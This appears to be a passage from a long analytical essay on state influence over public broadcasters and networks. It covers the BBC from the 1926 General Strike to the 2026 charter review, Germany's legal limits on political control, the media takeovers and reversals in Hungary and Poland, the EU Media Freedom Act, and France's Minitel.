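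The TUC included printers in the strike to control the news about its case, which closed friendly newspapers along with hostile ones. The British Library's *The General Strike at 100* reports that most national dailies could at first print only one or two pages. The Conservative government launched a paper, the *British Gazette*, with Winston Churchill, then chancellor of the exchequer, as editor. The TUC answered with the *British Worker*. Police surrounded the building where it was to be printed, and the TUC could print it only after Labour leaders appealed to the prime minister, Stanley Baldwin.

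The transport strike made both papers hard to distribute. Wood's *The Battle of the Bulletins* quotes a striker from St Helens in Lancashire, who remembered that people there treated the occasional copy as a curiosity. Radio did not have this problem, and by the end of 1926 about one in five households had a licence. Some people copied headlines from the radio into news sheets and sold them for pennies. The BBC had become the main source of national news within days, largely because its competitors had stopped printing.

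The BBC, whose licence was six months from renewal (International Churchill Society, 2013), was in a poor position to defy the government. Churchill wanted the government to take control of the company, but Baldwin's government left it formally independent. Churchill later complained that Reith had no right to be impartial "between the strikers and the nation".

Its coverage was nonetheless heavily one-sided. Wood, an archivist at the University of Warwick, writes that the news led with appeals for volunteers, transport updates and statements from the prime minister and home secretary. No trade unionists received comparable airtime. Spartacus Educational's *John Reith* adds that Reith turned down a direct request from the Labour leader, Ramsay MacDonald, to broadcast. The Archbishop of Canterbury, Randall Davidson, could not broadcast an appeal for compromise either.

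Accounts differ on who kept the archbishop off the air. The Church Times attributes the decision to the BBC, while a University of Southampton blog blames the prime minister, Baldwin. Spartacus Educational says that Reith first tried to let all sides comment and then gave in to Baldwin. These versions are compatible if Baldwin made his wishes known and Reith, who needed the BBC's licence renewed, carried them out.

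Reith seems to have been at least partly willing to censor. Lindsay (2026), in a blog post attacking the BBC's conduct, quotes him as saying that the BBC had to be "for the government". Reith also wrote in his diary that ministers "know that they can trust us not to be really impartial". This trust probably explains why Baldwin could resist Churchill. The government was already getting most of what it wanted, and listeners were more likely to believe a broadcaster that ministers had not seized.

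Some listeners noticed the slant. Ellen Wilkinson, a Labour MP, travelled more than 2,000 miles to speak at meetings during the strike. She reported bitter complaints that a service paid for by every class "should have given only one side during the dispute". Her audiences presumably favoured the strikers, so they do not represent the country. Her statement was the only criticism printed in the *Radio Times*, the BBC's own magazine, where it appeared among appreciative letters from other well-known people.

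The TUC later concluded that closing the newspapers had intensified feeling against it. The closures had silenced papers that might have argued the TUC's case and left the public with a broadcaster that would not do so.

Formal independence still had some value. The BBC kept its own management, and Baldwin left later prime ministers no precedent for taking it over. Hitler, by contrast, inherited stations that Papen's government had already nationalised.

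### Pressure without a takeover

Later governments also put pressure on the BBC, especially over war and foreign policy. In 1956 Britain and France attacked Egypt to regain control of the Suez Canal, and the operation divided the British public. In a 1968 parliamentary exchange recorded in Hansard's *BBC independence*, the Labour MP William Hamilton alleged that Anthony Eden, the prime minister in 1956, had threatened during the crisis to take over the BBC by law. Hamilton credited the firmness of the BBC's managers with preventing it. The minister responsible for broadcasting replied that he knew of a book making such allegations. Hamilton's statement, made 12 years after the event, is weak evidence that Eden made the threat, but it shows that politicians thought a government might attempt a takeover.

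In *Low Conspiracy?*, Goodwin treats Suez as one of three cases of deliberate government intervention. The other two concerned coverage of the hydrogen bomb in 1954–55 and *The War Game*, a 1960s BBC film about a nuclear attack on Britain. Goodwin argues that scholars have played down such episodes because they fear being accused of conspiracy theory. All three cases involved defence, where a government can most easily claim that the national interest requires restraint. The BBC's freedom to cover ordinary politics is therefore a poor guide to how it will behave in a crisis.

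Pressure can also work without an order from a minister. In 1965 the white minority government of Southern Rhodesia, a British colony, declared independence. History Today's *Smug since Suez?* found that the makers of *Panorama*, the BBC's main current affairs programme, restrained their coverage of the events leading up to this without direct censorship by the British government. They did so because they sensed pressure from senior managers, who were worried about government interference.

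Researchers find this kind of influence hard to measure. If a producer drops an idea because a manager might object, there may be no banned programme or letter from a minister to find. Producers also drop weak or unfair ideas, so a missing programme does not prove political pressure. *Smug since Suez?* calls for more research into how pressure from officials reached programme makers.

### Accusations of bias and deference

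The BBC's critics today disagree about the direction of its failings. In November 2025 the *Telegraph*, a conservative newspaper, published accusations of bias at the BBC, including in an edition of *Panorama*, and the dispute grew after the White House took notice. Barnett (2025), in *The political meddling that led to BBC crisis*, argues that much of the British press has a commercial interest in attacking a free and trusted competitor. Others oppose public funding of the media on principle. These motives justify checking the accusations carefully, but do not make them false. The UK government's Green Paper, which strongly supports the BBC, acknowledges "serious editorial and operational failings".

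People who believe the BBC is biased cannot lawfully stop paying for it without giving up live television on every channel, whereas readers of a biased newspaper can stop buying it. The compulsory fee therefore makes the BBC's duty of impartiality more demanding, because the BBC takes money from people whose views it may misrepresent.

Critics on the left think the BBC is too cautious. The London Review of Books' *Whose BBC* points to the director-general's refusal to broadcast a documentary about Israeli attacks on medical staff in Gaza, which troubled some BBC employees. The article argues that the BBC can never satisfy its opponents on the right, because they object to public service broadcasting itself as much as to any programme. The public could still see the documentary because Channel 4, another British broadcaster, later showed it. In 1926, they could not turn to another station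 to hear MacDonald or the archbishop.

A broadcaster can be attacked by both sides and still favour one of them, although broadcasters sometimes cite such attacks as a sign that they are getting the balance right. During the General Strike, Churchill thought the BBC too impartial and Wilkinson thought it one-sided, yet the coverage clearly favoured the government. Such complaints show that people disagree about where the middle is. Judging whether coverage was fair requires examining who received airtime and what the programmes left out.

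### Why people trust the BBC

The BBC remains one of the most trusted news providers in Britain, but that trust has weakened. The UK government reports that the share of people who trust BBC News has fallen by 15 percentage points since 2018. It also cites data from the Reuters Institute, a research centre at Oxford University, showing that distrust rose by 13 points between 2018 and 2025. The institute's surveys ask people to rate the trustworthiness of each outlet's news from 0 to 10, with 6 or more counted as trust and 4 or less as distrust. If both changes come from these surveys, the group in the middle hardly grew, so most of the lost trust became distrust rather than indifference.

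Other figures are sometimes mistaken for evidence of trust. The Green Paper says that 94% of British adults use the BBC in an average month, but people can watch its sport or drama while doubting its news. In a BBC survey, 83% of account holders thought it important that the BBC continue to "inform, educate and entertain". The question was about what the BBC should do, and the 872,701 respondents had chosen to take part.

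The BBC's independence might explain why people trust it more than many other outlets. It cannot easily explain the recent fall in trust, because the same charter has been in force throughout. Other news providers have suffered similar declines, which suggests a cause that affects the media generally. The BBC's work and conduct probably matter too, since some participants in Ofcom's research said scandals, including staff misconduct, had eroded their trust.

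Habit may also help explain trust in the BBC. Many adults grew up when the BBC had few competitors, and eight in ten still turn to it for general election results. In 2024/25, 70% of under-16s used the BBC each week, compared with 84% of adults. If habit supports trust, trust may fall further as these children grow up, although the figures measure use, not trust.

Competition could raise or lower trust in the BBC. People who can compare it with other outlets may trust it more because it compares well, but they also hear its rivals' attacks on it. The British figures cannot separate these effects. A better test would compare countries with similar media markets but different degrees of political control over public broadcasting. Even then, high trust would not prove independence, since the BBC received plenty of praise for its coverage in 1926.

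### The dispute over a permanent charter

The government opened its review of the charter on 16 December 2025. The public consultation closed on 10 March 2026 and drew more than 110,000 responses, according to the British Broadcasting Challenge's *BBC Charter Review*. The BBC published its 100-page response, *A BBC for All*, on 5 March. In it, the BBC called for major reform and, as Screen Daily (2026) reports, described the expiry of each charter as an "existential threat". The BBC's chair, Samir Shah, had earlier complained of almost perpetual government review and argued for a permanent charter.

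Reith's experience in 1926 supports this argument, because a broadcaster whose legal authority is about to run out has a reason to please the people who renew it. A permanent charter would also help the BBC plan. The Green Paper accepts that an end date creates uncertainty and notes the view that it gives politicians a chance to interfere. But it defends regular reviews as a way for the public and Parliament to hold the BBC to account and adapt it to changes in the media.

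In March 2026 Lisa Nandy, the culture secretary, said that the BBC should no longer face closure if the government failed to agree a new charter in time. Under her plan, ministers would still renegotiate its terms, structures and funding every several years. The Media Reform Coalition's *A permanent Charter is not enough to stop government control* (2026) objected that permanence alone would leave the government's influence in place. This criticism is persuasive because governments have replaced every previous charter, so abolition has been a remote threat, while decisions about money and appointments come up regularly.

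James Harding, a former head of BBC News, has proposed giving the BBC independence like that of the Bank of England, Britain's central bank, which sets interest rates without ministers' approval. The Bank has a permanent charter, but the Green Paper points out that detailed legislation accompanies it. The comparison is also imperfect because ministers give the Bank a numerical inflation target that anyone can check it against, and no such number exists for impartial news. A BBC with the Bank's freedom would need some other way to answer for its failures.

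Parliament's committees have proposed changes that go further than Nandy's. On 1 October the House of Commons committee responsible for the media recommended an end to political appointments to the BBC's board, according to the UK Parliament's *BBC Royal Charter Review* (2026). This would remove the government's power to appoint board members, which a permanent charter would leave in place. But the board could become insular if it chose all its own members, so the reform's success would depend on who made the appointments.

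The committee also wanted to scrap charter renewal and extend the licence fee beyond television (Cooper-Fiske, 2026). A House of Lords committee, more concerned with money, warned in a letter that the BBC would have to do less elsewhere if ministers gave it new duties without the funds to perform them (UK Parliament, 2026). A government could weaken the BBC's news in this way even if it never interfered in appointments.

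On 29 November, Stan relayed a *Sunday Times* report that the government planned to charge the licence fee to people who use Netflix, Prime Video or Disney+. Households that watch only these services can currently avoid the fee. Under the reported plan, they would have to pay for the BBC or give up the streaming services too. This would make the BBC's income more secure by making it harder to opt out. *PM says BBC licence fee must be 'fair to everyone'* (Hibbs, 2026) links the speculation to a petition with 600,000 signatures. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, told MPs on 30 November that the government had not made a decision.

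## Rules against state control of broadcasters in Germany, Hungary and Poland

Ministers in Germany have much less power over public broadcasting than British ministers have over the BBC. German ministers may not control a broadcaster, people linked to the state may fill no more than a third of the seats on its supervisory bodies, and experts recommend the level of the household fee. Hungary and Poland also had legal protections, but their governments still gained control over the content of public broadcasters, after 2010 in Hungary and after 2015 in Poland.

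### Why Germany has many public broadcasters

After 1945 the Western Allies wanted to end all state influence over German broadcasting, which was already centralised when Hitler took it over. According to the Federal Constitutional Court's *First Television Case* (1961), they confiscated the radio stations and gradually handed them to new public corporations that managed their own affairs. The corporations also received the studios and transmitters that had belonged to the postal service and the national broadcasting company, so the postal authorities lost their hold over them.

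By 1961 West Germany had nine such corporations, each serving one or more federal states. They shared a national television channel through the ARD association. A chancellor could no longer control the news through one national office, and rival parties governed some of the states.

Politicians remained involved in broadcasting after it was divided up. The British modelled the corporation in their zone on the BBC. Its first administrative council was meant to represent the main groups in society, but according to Jäckel's *Eine kleine Geschichte der Rundfunkjustiz* (2026), its members were four Social Democratic and three Christian Democratic politicians. Konrad Adenauer, the Christian Democratic chancellor, complained in 1950 that the British had put public opinion in the hands of the Social Democrats.

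### The 1961 ruling against a government television company

When frequencies for a second television channel became available, Adenauer saw a chance to create a broadcaster under federal control. His government planned it with state premiers from its own political camp, and the Social Democratic premiers learned of the plan by letter in mid-July 1960. On 22 July the premiers of both camps made counter-proposals. Adenauer refused to wait and founded the company, Deutschland-Fernsehen GmbH, three days later, before his letter of refusal had arrived.

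The company had only 23,000 marks in capital. A federal minister held almost half of it in trust for the states, but none of them wanted to join, and within a month the federal government owned all the shares. The company's charter created a supervisory council. Churches, the Central Council of Jews, employers and trade unions nominated five of its members, and the government could nominate up to ten.

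Hamburg and Hesse, both led by Social Democrats, took the federal government to court and won. The judges held that the federal government was responsible only for transmission technology, and the states for organising broadcasters. They also found that the federal government had breached its duty of good faith by negotiating only with its political allies.

The ruling's most lasting part concerned Article 5 of the constitution, which protects freedom of broadcasting. The judges reasoned that Germany had many competing newspapers, but scarce frequencies and high costs would keep the number of broadcasters small. The law therefore had to ensure that a range of social groups could influence each broadcaster, and the state could not dominate any of them "directly or indirectly".

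The government pointed to the programming principles in the company's charter. The Federal Constitutional Court answered that only a law could provide the necessary protection, because the owner could change the charter at any time, or dissolve the company and start again with new people. The BBC's charter has much the same weakness.

The ruling stopped governments from setting up their own broadcaster and relying on a friendly board to make it look independent. The states founded the second channel themselves as a public corporation, ZDF, which went on air on 1 April 1963. But the judges had also allowed representatives of the state a reasonable share of seats on a broadcaster's governing bodies, without setting a limit.

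### The 2014 limit on politicians' seats

In 2009 ZDF's administrative council, which Christian Democrats and their allies dominated, refused to renew the contract of the editor-in-chief, Nikolaus Brender. The Local's *Court* (2014) reports that Roland Koch, the premier of Hesse and the council's vice-chair, led the opposition to Brender. According to Bron of the Institute of European Media Law, the state premiers tried to reform ZDF's rules but failed to agree in March 2010, and Kurt Beck, the premier of Rhineland-Palatinate, then announced that he would go to court. Hamburg also brought a case.

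ZDF had two supervisory bodies. The television council set programme guidelines and elected the director-general, and the administrative council supervised the business. Of the television council's 77 members, 34 (44%) had links to the state: the states sent 16, the political parties 12, the federal government three and local authorities three. The state premiers also chose many of the members who were supposed to represent the rest of society, picking 16 freely and others from shortlists of three.

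Much of the council's work took place in "circles of friends", informal groups that met before decisions and largely followed party lines. In response, the Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of the First Senate of 25 March 2014* (2014) capped state-linked members at one third of each body and its committees.

The director-general needs the votes of three-fifths of the television council, so a large minority can block a candidate. The states later cut the council to 60 seats from January 2016, as Observacom's *Public Media in Germany* reports. The cap means that state-linked members can no longer block a candidate without help:

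| | Before the ruling | From 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Seats on the television council | 77 | 60 |
| State-linked members | 34 | At most 20 |
| Votes needed to elect a director-general | 47 | 36 |
| Votes needed to block a candidate | 31 | 25 |

How well such a cap works depends on how it defines a politician. The judges counted anyone who has political decision-making power or is competing for an office that carries it. That includes ministers, members of parliament, mayors and people sent by parties, but not judges or university representatives. Leading party figures cannot avoid the cap by representing a charity or a trade union, though ordinary party members can still take such seats.

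The Federal Constitutional Court also restricted some less visible means of control. Premiers must now generally accept the people whom social groups propose. The bodies that send members can remove them only for important reasons, and the public must be able to learn who sits on the councils and what they discuss. Informal party groups remain legal. These rules would have made it harder for one political camp to push out Brender, but they came more than four years after he lost his post.

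German legislatures can still tell broadcasters in general terms what to provide. In 2025 the court upheld a rule requiring rbb, the broadcaster for Berlin and Brandenburg, to air a minimum amount of regional programming. The European Audiovisual Observatory explains that the quota took up little airtime and left journalists free to decide the content.

### The commission that recommends the fee

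A government that cannot choose a broadcaster's editors may still be able to punish the broadcaster financially. Germany tries to prevent this with a commission of independent experts known by its German initials, KEF. Broadcasters submit their financial needs to the commission, which checks whether the requests are economical and recommends a monthly household fee. The states then decide whether to adopt the recommended fee.

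The Constitutional Court allows the states to depart from a recommendation only for reasons that others can check. This rule is meant to stop politicians from cutting the fee because they dislike the news. The last stage is the weak point because all 16 states have to approve an increase. In 2020 Saxony-Anhalt blocked one by itself. The court ordered the increase the following year, which brought the fee to €18.36.

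The commission recommended a further increase, to €18.94 from January 2025, but several states blocked it, partly because of the broadcasters' high reserves and unfinished reforms (European Audiovisual Observatory, 2026). ARD and ZDF complained to the court in November 2024. In February 2026 the commission lowered its recommendation to €18.64 from 2027, mainly because the broadcasters' income had grown.

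The lower figure gives some support to politicians who thought €18.94 too high. But the KEF (2026) points out that its estimates of need and fee income had each changed by less than 1%. If the states had adopted the original fee, the surplus would have gone into a reserve to keep the next fee lower. The KEF maintains that the states have given no verifiable reasons for their refusal.

The judges heard the case in June 2026 but have postponed their ruling until the first quarter of 2027, so the fee will remain at €18.36 for now, according to SatelliFax's *Bericht* (2026). Some states have also blocked a reform that would have based the approval procedure on objections. Even if the broadcasters win, the states will have kept the fee about 3% below the original recommendation for more than two years. The commission has slowed financial pressure and made it easier to see, but has not prevented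 it.

### How Hungary's government took control

Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, won two-thirds of the seats in parliament in 2010, enough to change the constitution without the opposition. It began its media changes with laws that created a new media authority, whose president the prime minister appointed for nine years. The president also chaired a five-member Media Council, to which the Fidesz majority elected only its own nominees, also for nine years. Long terms can protect a regulator from the next government, but these also allowed Fidesz's nominees to stay in office even if voters removed the party from power.

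The government then merged the work of public television, radio and the national news agency, MTI, into an organisation called MTVA. The chair of the Media Council chose its head. MTVA employed the journalists and managed the money and the archives, so the broadcasters had little to run, although they were legally responsible for the programmes. About 1,000 employees lost their jobs in 2011.

The government also gained influence through funding. Hungary had abolished its household fee in 2002, so public media depended on a budget that the ruling majority approved. MTI also began giving its news away, which made it hard for independent agencies to compete and put government-friendly reports into outlets that could not afford their own reporters. In 2018 the owners of more than 400 pro-government private outlets handed them to a single foundation. Hungarians could still switch channels, but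 more of the alternatives carried the same pro-government message.

### How Poland's government took control

The Law and Justice party won an absolute majority in Poland in October 2015, but not enough seats to change the constitution, so it used ordinary laws. At the end of December, parliament passed an act that ended the terms of the managers and supervisory boards of the public broadcasters and let the treasury minister appoint new ones. Jacek Kurski, a former Law and Justice politician, took over the television company, TVP, in January 2016. More than 200 journalists resigned or lost their jobs that year.

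Poland's constitution already provided for an independent regulator, the National Broadcasting Council. In June 2016 parliament bypassed it by creating a second body, the National Media Council, to hire and dismiss the broadcasters' managers. Parliament's lower house chose three of the new council's five members, and the president, an ally of the ruling Law and Justice party, appointed the other two from opposition nominees. This gave the ruling party a permanent majority of one.

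The Constitutional Tribunal ruled in December 2016 that the government could not exclude the constitutional regulator from these appointments. The government did not comply, and its own appointees soon controlled the tribunal. Many households did not pay the licence fee, and the state increasingly covered the gap with grants, which made TVP dependent on the goodwill of the politicians it reported on. In 2020 the grants came to nearly 2 billion zloty, about €450 million.

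### Effects on content, audiences and trust

News coverage changed greatly in both countries. Observers from the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) who monitored Hungary's 2018 election found that the main public news channel devoted about three-fifths of its political coverage to the government and ruling parties. Nearly all of that coverage was positive, while about four-fifths of the channel's coverage of the opposition was negative. In the 2022 campaign, the opposition's candidate for prime minister, Péter Márki-Zay, had five minutes on public television, the legal minimum.

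During Poland's 2020 presidential campaign, a journalists' association examined two weeks of TVP's main evening news. More than nine in ten items about the incumbent, Andrzej Duda, were positive, and more than eight in ten about his main rival, Rafał Trzaskowski, were negative. The association was a critic of the government, but OSCE observers also concluded that TVP had served Duda's campaign. Duda won by about two percentage points, so the result would have changed if just over 1% of voters had switched from him to Trzaskowski. Nobody has shown that TVP swayed that many voters.

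The evidence on trust is less clear. In a 2024 Reuters Institute survey, only 23% of Hungarians said they trusted most news most of the time, tied with Greece for the lowest figure among 47 countries. But Greece had no comparable takeover, and the question covered all news, including outlets critical of Orbán.

Control of public media did not keep either party in power indefinitely. Law and Justice lost its majority in October 2023, and Orbán lost the April 2026 election after 16 years in office. Lrytas' *P. Magyaras* (2026) notes that media control had been a pillar of his rule. But he had won three elections under the system he built, and biased coverage can affect a close election even if it does not decide every one.

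### Poland's reversal in December 2023

Poland's new coalition could not easily change the law, because President Duda could veto its bills. On 19 December 2023 parliament's lower house passed a resolution calling for the repair of public media. The culture minister, Bartłomiej Sienkiewicz, then dismissed the managers and supervisory boards of the public media companies, relying on the state's rights as their owner. TVP's news channel went off the air the next day, while Law and Justice politicians occupied the broadcasters' buildings.

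Duda then vetoed 3 billion zloty of funding for public media, and Sienkiewicz put the companies into liquidation, which let him appoint liquidators to run them. Supporters argued that the National Media Council was unconstitutional, so the minister had no lawful body to turn to. Critics, including some human rights lawyers who had opposed the earlier takeover, replied that a minister had again chosen who ran the news. Courts disagreed about whether to register the changes.

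The new managers could make TVP's news fairer, but many viewers who had liked the old TVP switched to TV Republika, a right-wing private channel. Within about a year, TV Republika had grown from a marginal station into one of the country's leading news channels.

### Hungary after the 2026 election

Péter Magyar, whose Tisza party defeated Orbán, had promised to suspend public news programmes until they could offer balanced coverage, according to HNonline's *Tisza predloží návrh na úplnú transformáciu verejnoprávnych médií v Maďarsku* (2026). Unlike the Polish coalition, his government pursued its changes through legislation. Pester Lloyd's *Echte öffentliche Medien statt Parteipropaganda* (2026) describes a bill to abolish MTVA, make MTI independent and create new supervisory bodies. These include a public media council that would monitor compliance with a public service charter, according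 to Teraz.sk's *Strana Tisza chce vrátiť verejnoprávne médiá maďarskej verejnosti* (2026).

Parliament passed the law on 23 June, and the existing managers' terms ended four days later, according to ta3's *Radikálna reforma v Maďarsku prešla* (2026). On 7 July the state broadcaster's television channels showed an apology instead of their programmes. Euronews' *Hungary pulls plug on state broadcaster in post-Orbán purge* (2026) reports that the government had installed interim managers and sacked staff accused of favouring Orbán. Radio news also stopped, according to Público's *La televisión pública de Hungría deja de emitir y se disculpa* (2026).

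The broadcaster said the suspension of its news was temporary, and the government said it wanted to make public media "independent and credible" (HRT, *Mađarska državna televizija obustavila informativni program*, 2026). Orbán called the move despotic and told people to follow private media close to his party (Јаковљевић, *Државни медији у Мађарској без информативног програма*, 2026). In late July the government began consulting experts, journalists and civil society to prepare advice for the broadcaster's future managing director (Pester Lloyd, *Ungarn startet Expertenforum zur Reform der öffentlich-rechtlichen Medien*, 2026). The government thus removed the old managers before it had settled how the new system would work.

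Portfolio's *Heteken belül megváltozhat Magyarország közmédiája* (2026) warned before the vote that the bill corrected some past mistakes but kept legal loopholes that had caused trouble. It also criticised how fast the bill was moving. Individual members of parliament had introduced it, a route Fidesz used for its media laws in 2010. The new managers may well produce fairer news, but a later majority could use the same loopholes to replace them.

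### Article 5 of the European Media Freedom Act

The European Union's Media Freedom Act, which has applied since 8 August 2025, prohibits several of these methods. Article 5 requires member states to ensure that public service media are editorially independent and offer a range of information and opinions impartially.

States must appoint the broadcasters' leaders through open procedures, using criteria set in advance, and for terms long enough to protect their independence. They may dismiss a leader early only in exceptional cases, when the person no longer meets conditions already set by national law. They must give the leader notice and reasons, and the leader must be able to challenge the dismissal in court. Funding must be adequate and predictable and follow criteria set in advance. An independent body, or another mechanism free from government influence, must monitor compliance and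 publish its findings.

Poland's law of December 2015 would almost certainly have broken the rule on dismissals, because it removed every manager at once without examining anyone's conduct. Hungary's law of June 2026 raises the same problem. The new government could argue that the old managers owed their posts to a system that itself violated Article 5, but the article makes no explicit exception for replacing the managers of a broadcaster captured by an earlier government. Those managers could therefore use rules meant for independent journalists to stay in their jobs. A broad exception, however, could let any new government dismiss its predecessor's managers by claiming that the broadcaster had been captured.

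The European Commission can enforce these rules by taking a member state to the EU's Court of Justice, which can eventually impose fines, but such cases often last years. Portfolio mentions EU objections to Hungary's media rules, but the managers' terms ended because the government changed. Article 5 had applied for more than ten months when parliament removed them.

### Whether anyone has really tested Germany's rules

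German politicians have tried to gain influence over broadcasters several times. Adenauer founded his own company, which the rules blocked completely. Koch and his allies pushed out an editor, Brender, despite the rules. State governments withheld a fee increase, which the rules have so far not secured. This record suggests that the rules work well against an open takeover and less well against pressure through appointments and budgets.

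None of these German politicians tried as hard to control broadcasters as Orbán or Law and Justice did. Adenauer accepted the Constitutional Court's decision, and the states changed ZDF's rules after 2014. Poland's constitutional protection failed when the government ignored a ruling and its appointees took over the tribunal. If a German government did the same, nobody would be left to enforce the one-third limit. German parties recognised this danger in December 2024 and wrote the Constitutional Court's basic structure into the constitution so that a simple majority could not change it.

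Germany's federal system gives it a protection that Hungary and Poland lacked. A party needs two-thirds of both the national parliament and the chamber of state governments to change the constitution, and the agreement of all 16 states to rewrite ZDF's rules. It could not gain that much power in one election, whereas the elections of 2010 in Hungary and 2015 in Poland gave one party enough power to replace the people in charge of the news. But the same division of power lets a single German state block the fee or withdraw from its broadcasting treaties, so a hostile party could weaken public broadcasting more easily than it could take it over.

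## Minitel, the free terminal of the French state

Minitel was a small screen and keyboard that plugged into the telephone line. The French state telephone company, later called France Télécom, lent the terminal to households and ran the network, while newspapers, banks, shops and thousands of other organisations ran the services. This division of labour separated the state from the content, whereas public broadcasters rely on rules meant to keep politicians away from programme makers. South Korea would partly repeat this arrangement by admitting outside developers to AI for All.

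### A terminal in place of the telephone book

In the 1970s France had one of the worst telephone networks in the industrialised world, and its leaders worried about American dominance in computing. A 1978 report to the president recommended combining telephones with computers, according to Julien Mailland and Kevin Driscoll's article *Minitel* (IEEE Spectrum, 2017). Minitel opened in 1982.

At first, households would not pay for a terminal with nothing to use it for, and companies would not build services for people without terminals. Revue française des télécommunications (1986), the telephone company's own magazine, explains that the company tackled both problems by creating the first service itself, an electronic telephone directory, and giving people the terminal they needed to use it. Britain had concentrated on helping firms offer services on its own system, Prestel, which by the French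 company's account attracted few users outside business.

Not everyone got the terminal for free. *The Teletel/Minitel System in France* (Hart, 1988) reports that 1.146 million of the 1.3 million terminals in use at the end of 1985 were on free loan. The company charged 85 francs a month for the others, because it offered free terminals only in areas where Minitel was replacing the printed directory.

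People could refuse a Minitel, but refusing became less convenient. The company announced that it would stop printing directories, so people without a terminal would have to look up numbers on one at the post office. Later the government required people to use Minitel for some official tasks, such as registering at a university, although they could use a public terminal instead of having one at home.

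OECD's *France's Experience with the Minitel* (1998) gives France Télécom's figures for its growth:

| Year | Terminals | Services | Hours of use a year, without the directory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1983 | 120,000 | no figure | no figure |
| 1985 | 1.9 million | 1,889 | no figure |
| 1987 | 3.4 million | 7,196 | 52 million |
| 1989 | 5.1 million | 12,377 | 70 million |
| 1993 | 6.5 million | 23,227 | 90 million |
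| 1997 | 6.2 million | 25,201 | 83 million |

About 17 million people used Minitel in 1997, at home, at work or elsewhere. Although the terminals were free, people with higher incomes and more education were far more likely to have one and to use its services. In a 1994 survey, two-thirds of those who did not use a Minitel at home said it was too expensive. Running costs had been a similar barrier to radio in Germany.

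History of Information's *The Minitel* cites a France Télécom estimate of 25 million users at the end of 1999, when people could also reach the network from a personal computer. France Télécom closed the network on 30 June 2012.

### How the Kiosk charged for services

From 1984, a system called the Kiosk let people pay for Minitel services through their telephone bill. In early 1986, a user who wanted a train timetable dialled 3615 on the telephone. The exchange connected the call to a machine that linked the telephone network to the Transpac data network. After a high-pitched tone, the user pressed a key on the Minitel, and a welcome page appeared.

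The user then typed a short code for the service, such as SNCF for the national railway. The access point grouped the typed characters into small packets, labelled them with their destination and sent them to the railway's computer. The railway's pages came back by the same route.

During the call, the exchange added 0.77 francs to the user's telephone bill every 45 seconds, or 61.60 francs for a full hour. The telephone company paid 38.50 francs of this to the service and kept 23.10 francs, or 37.5%. Hart puts the company's share at about 30%, and Mailland and Driscoll put it at a third, so the split may have varied over time or between services.

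Each service received a single payment for all its callers and did not need to know anyone's name, address or card number. This made it much easier to start a small service, because the owner did not have to bill callers or pursue those who failed to pay. Services that needed to identify callers, such as banks, asked for a password. Many of these used another number, 3614, which cost callers less and earned the service nothing.

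Because users paid by the minute, a service that answered quickly earned less than one that kept them waiting, at least until they gave up on it. The telephone company also earned more from longer calls, so it had little financial reason to object.

### What the telephone company could see

The Kiosk protected people's privacy from the services and from anyone who saw the phone bill. Even an itemised bill showed only that someone had called 3615, not whether they had read a newspaper or visited a sex-chat service.

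The telephone company could learn more. It knew which line to charge and how long each call lasted, and it had to measure the time callers spent on each service to pay that service. It also planned to let access points set the price according to the code the user typed, starting in mid-1986. An access point would then have to match the chosen service to the caller's line during the call. The company could presumably have stored the service and the line together, but that does not mean it did.

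The design may not have hidden what people wrote, either. The company had ordered 50,000 card readers for a trial that would include encryption, which suggests that ordinary sessions were not encrypted. The Kiosk therefore kept users anonymous to the services by technical means, but their privacy from the state depended on the law and the company's restraint.

Service operators could also study users without knowing their names. Michel Landaret ran Grétel, an early service in Strasbourg sponsored by a local newspaper. Rheingold recounts in *Telematique and Messageries Roses* that Landaret's team monitored what users did and ran social experiments on them. In one, the team gave false information to a single well-connected user, and it reached as many as 4,000 people within two days.

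Users sometimes objected to a threat to their privacy. In late 1984, engineers added a feature that saved the last page a user had visited, so the user could resume there after an interruption. Newspapers warned of Big Brother, and people returned about 3,000 terminals in protest. That was a small share of the several hundred thousand in use, and the newspapers had a commercial interest in attacking Minitel, but the company soon removed the feature.

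### The newspapers and the right to run a service

Newspapers opposed the project before most people had seen a terminal. *Le Monde* predicted that it would dig the grave of the written press. François-Régis Hutin, who edited *Ouest-France*, the country's largest daily, also objected on political grounds. According to an annotation to an online copy of Hart's article, Hutin remarked that Moscow had no phone book and warned that an authoritarian government or an invader could shut down an electronic one.

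The state won the newspapers over with money and privileges. The telephone company helped pay for their first online services and approved news services early to reassure its critics. It also restricted who could earn money through the Kiosk. In January 1986, only press and communication companies and public bodies could.

Entrepreneurs soon found ways around this rule. Some printed token newspapers, known as the "ghost press", to qualify as publishers, while others bought access from companies that already had it. The administration usually connected them willingly and took its share of their income. So the rule probably did more to raise the cost of starting a service than to keep determined people out.

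The state had to approve every computer that joined the network, so it could have excluded its critics. It does not seem to have used this power to impose a political line. Mailland and Driscoll write that the network treated all approved services alike and that the administration occasionally barred one for breaking the law, for instance by serving as a market for prostitution. A service could sue if the administration acted arbitrarily. *Building and Defending the Alternative Internet* (Pétin and Tréguer, 2018) describes 3615 Alter, which carried news and discussion forums for activist groups. The philosopher Félix Guattari helped set it up in 1986.

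Separating the device from the content worked mainly because other organisations owned the computers that held the content. A French minister who disliked a newspaper's service could try to cut it off, but could not quietly rewrite its pages. On Prestel, by contrast, the British Post Office kept all the pages on its own mainframe.

### Chat and the student strike

The planners expected people to use Minitel to look things up, and were surprised by how much users wanted to talk to each other. Staff at the Grétel service had built a tool for messaging users who were having trouble. One user broke into it to chat with friends, and the staff then made chat an official feature. Six months later, users were spending a combined 700 hours a day on Grétel, compared with 100 to 300 in a trial at Vélizy, near Paris, which offered information but no chat.

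Henri de Maublanc, then an executive at the telephone company, recalled that the network's designers thought he was crazy when he proposed selling it as a way to communicate. By 1986, anonymous chat was by far the most popular kind of service, according to Time magazine.

Students used Minitel that year to organise a national strike through the messaging service of the left-wing newspaper *Libération*. Study Hall's *Sick of the Internet?* reports that they coordinated mostly by Minitel and that trade unions later followed their example. Neither this account nor Rheingold's measures how much of the organising took place online, so the strike might well have happened without Minitel. But it shows that protesters could use a state network to organise, which nobody could have done with a wired loudspeaker. The newspapers' special access to the Kiosk, originally a concession to a worried industry,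 gave the students a channel that the government did not edit.

By 1987, Minitel users were spending 2 million hours a month, close to half of all consumer use, on "pink" chat services for flirting and talking about sex. These services paid people, often young men pretending to be women, to join the conversations and keep customers online. Regional newspapers owned many of the services.

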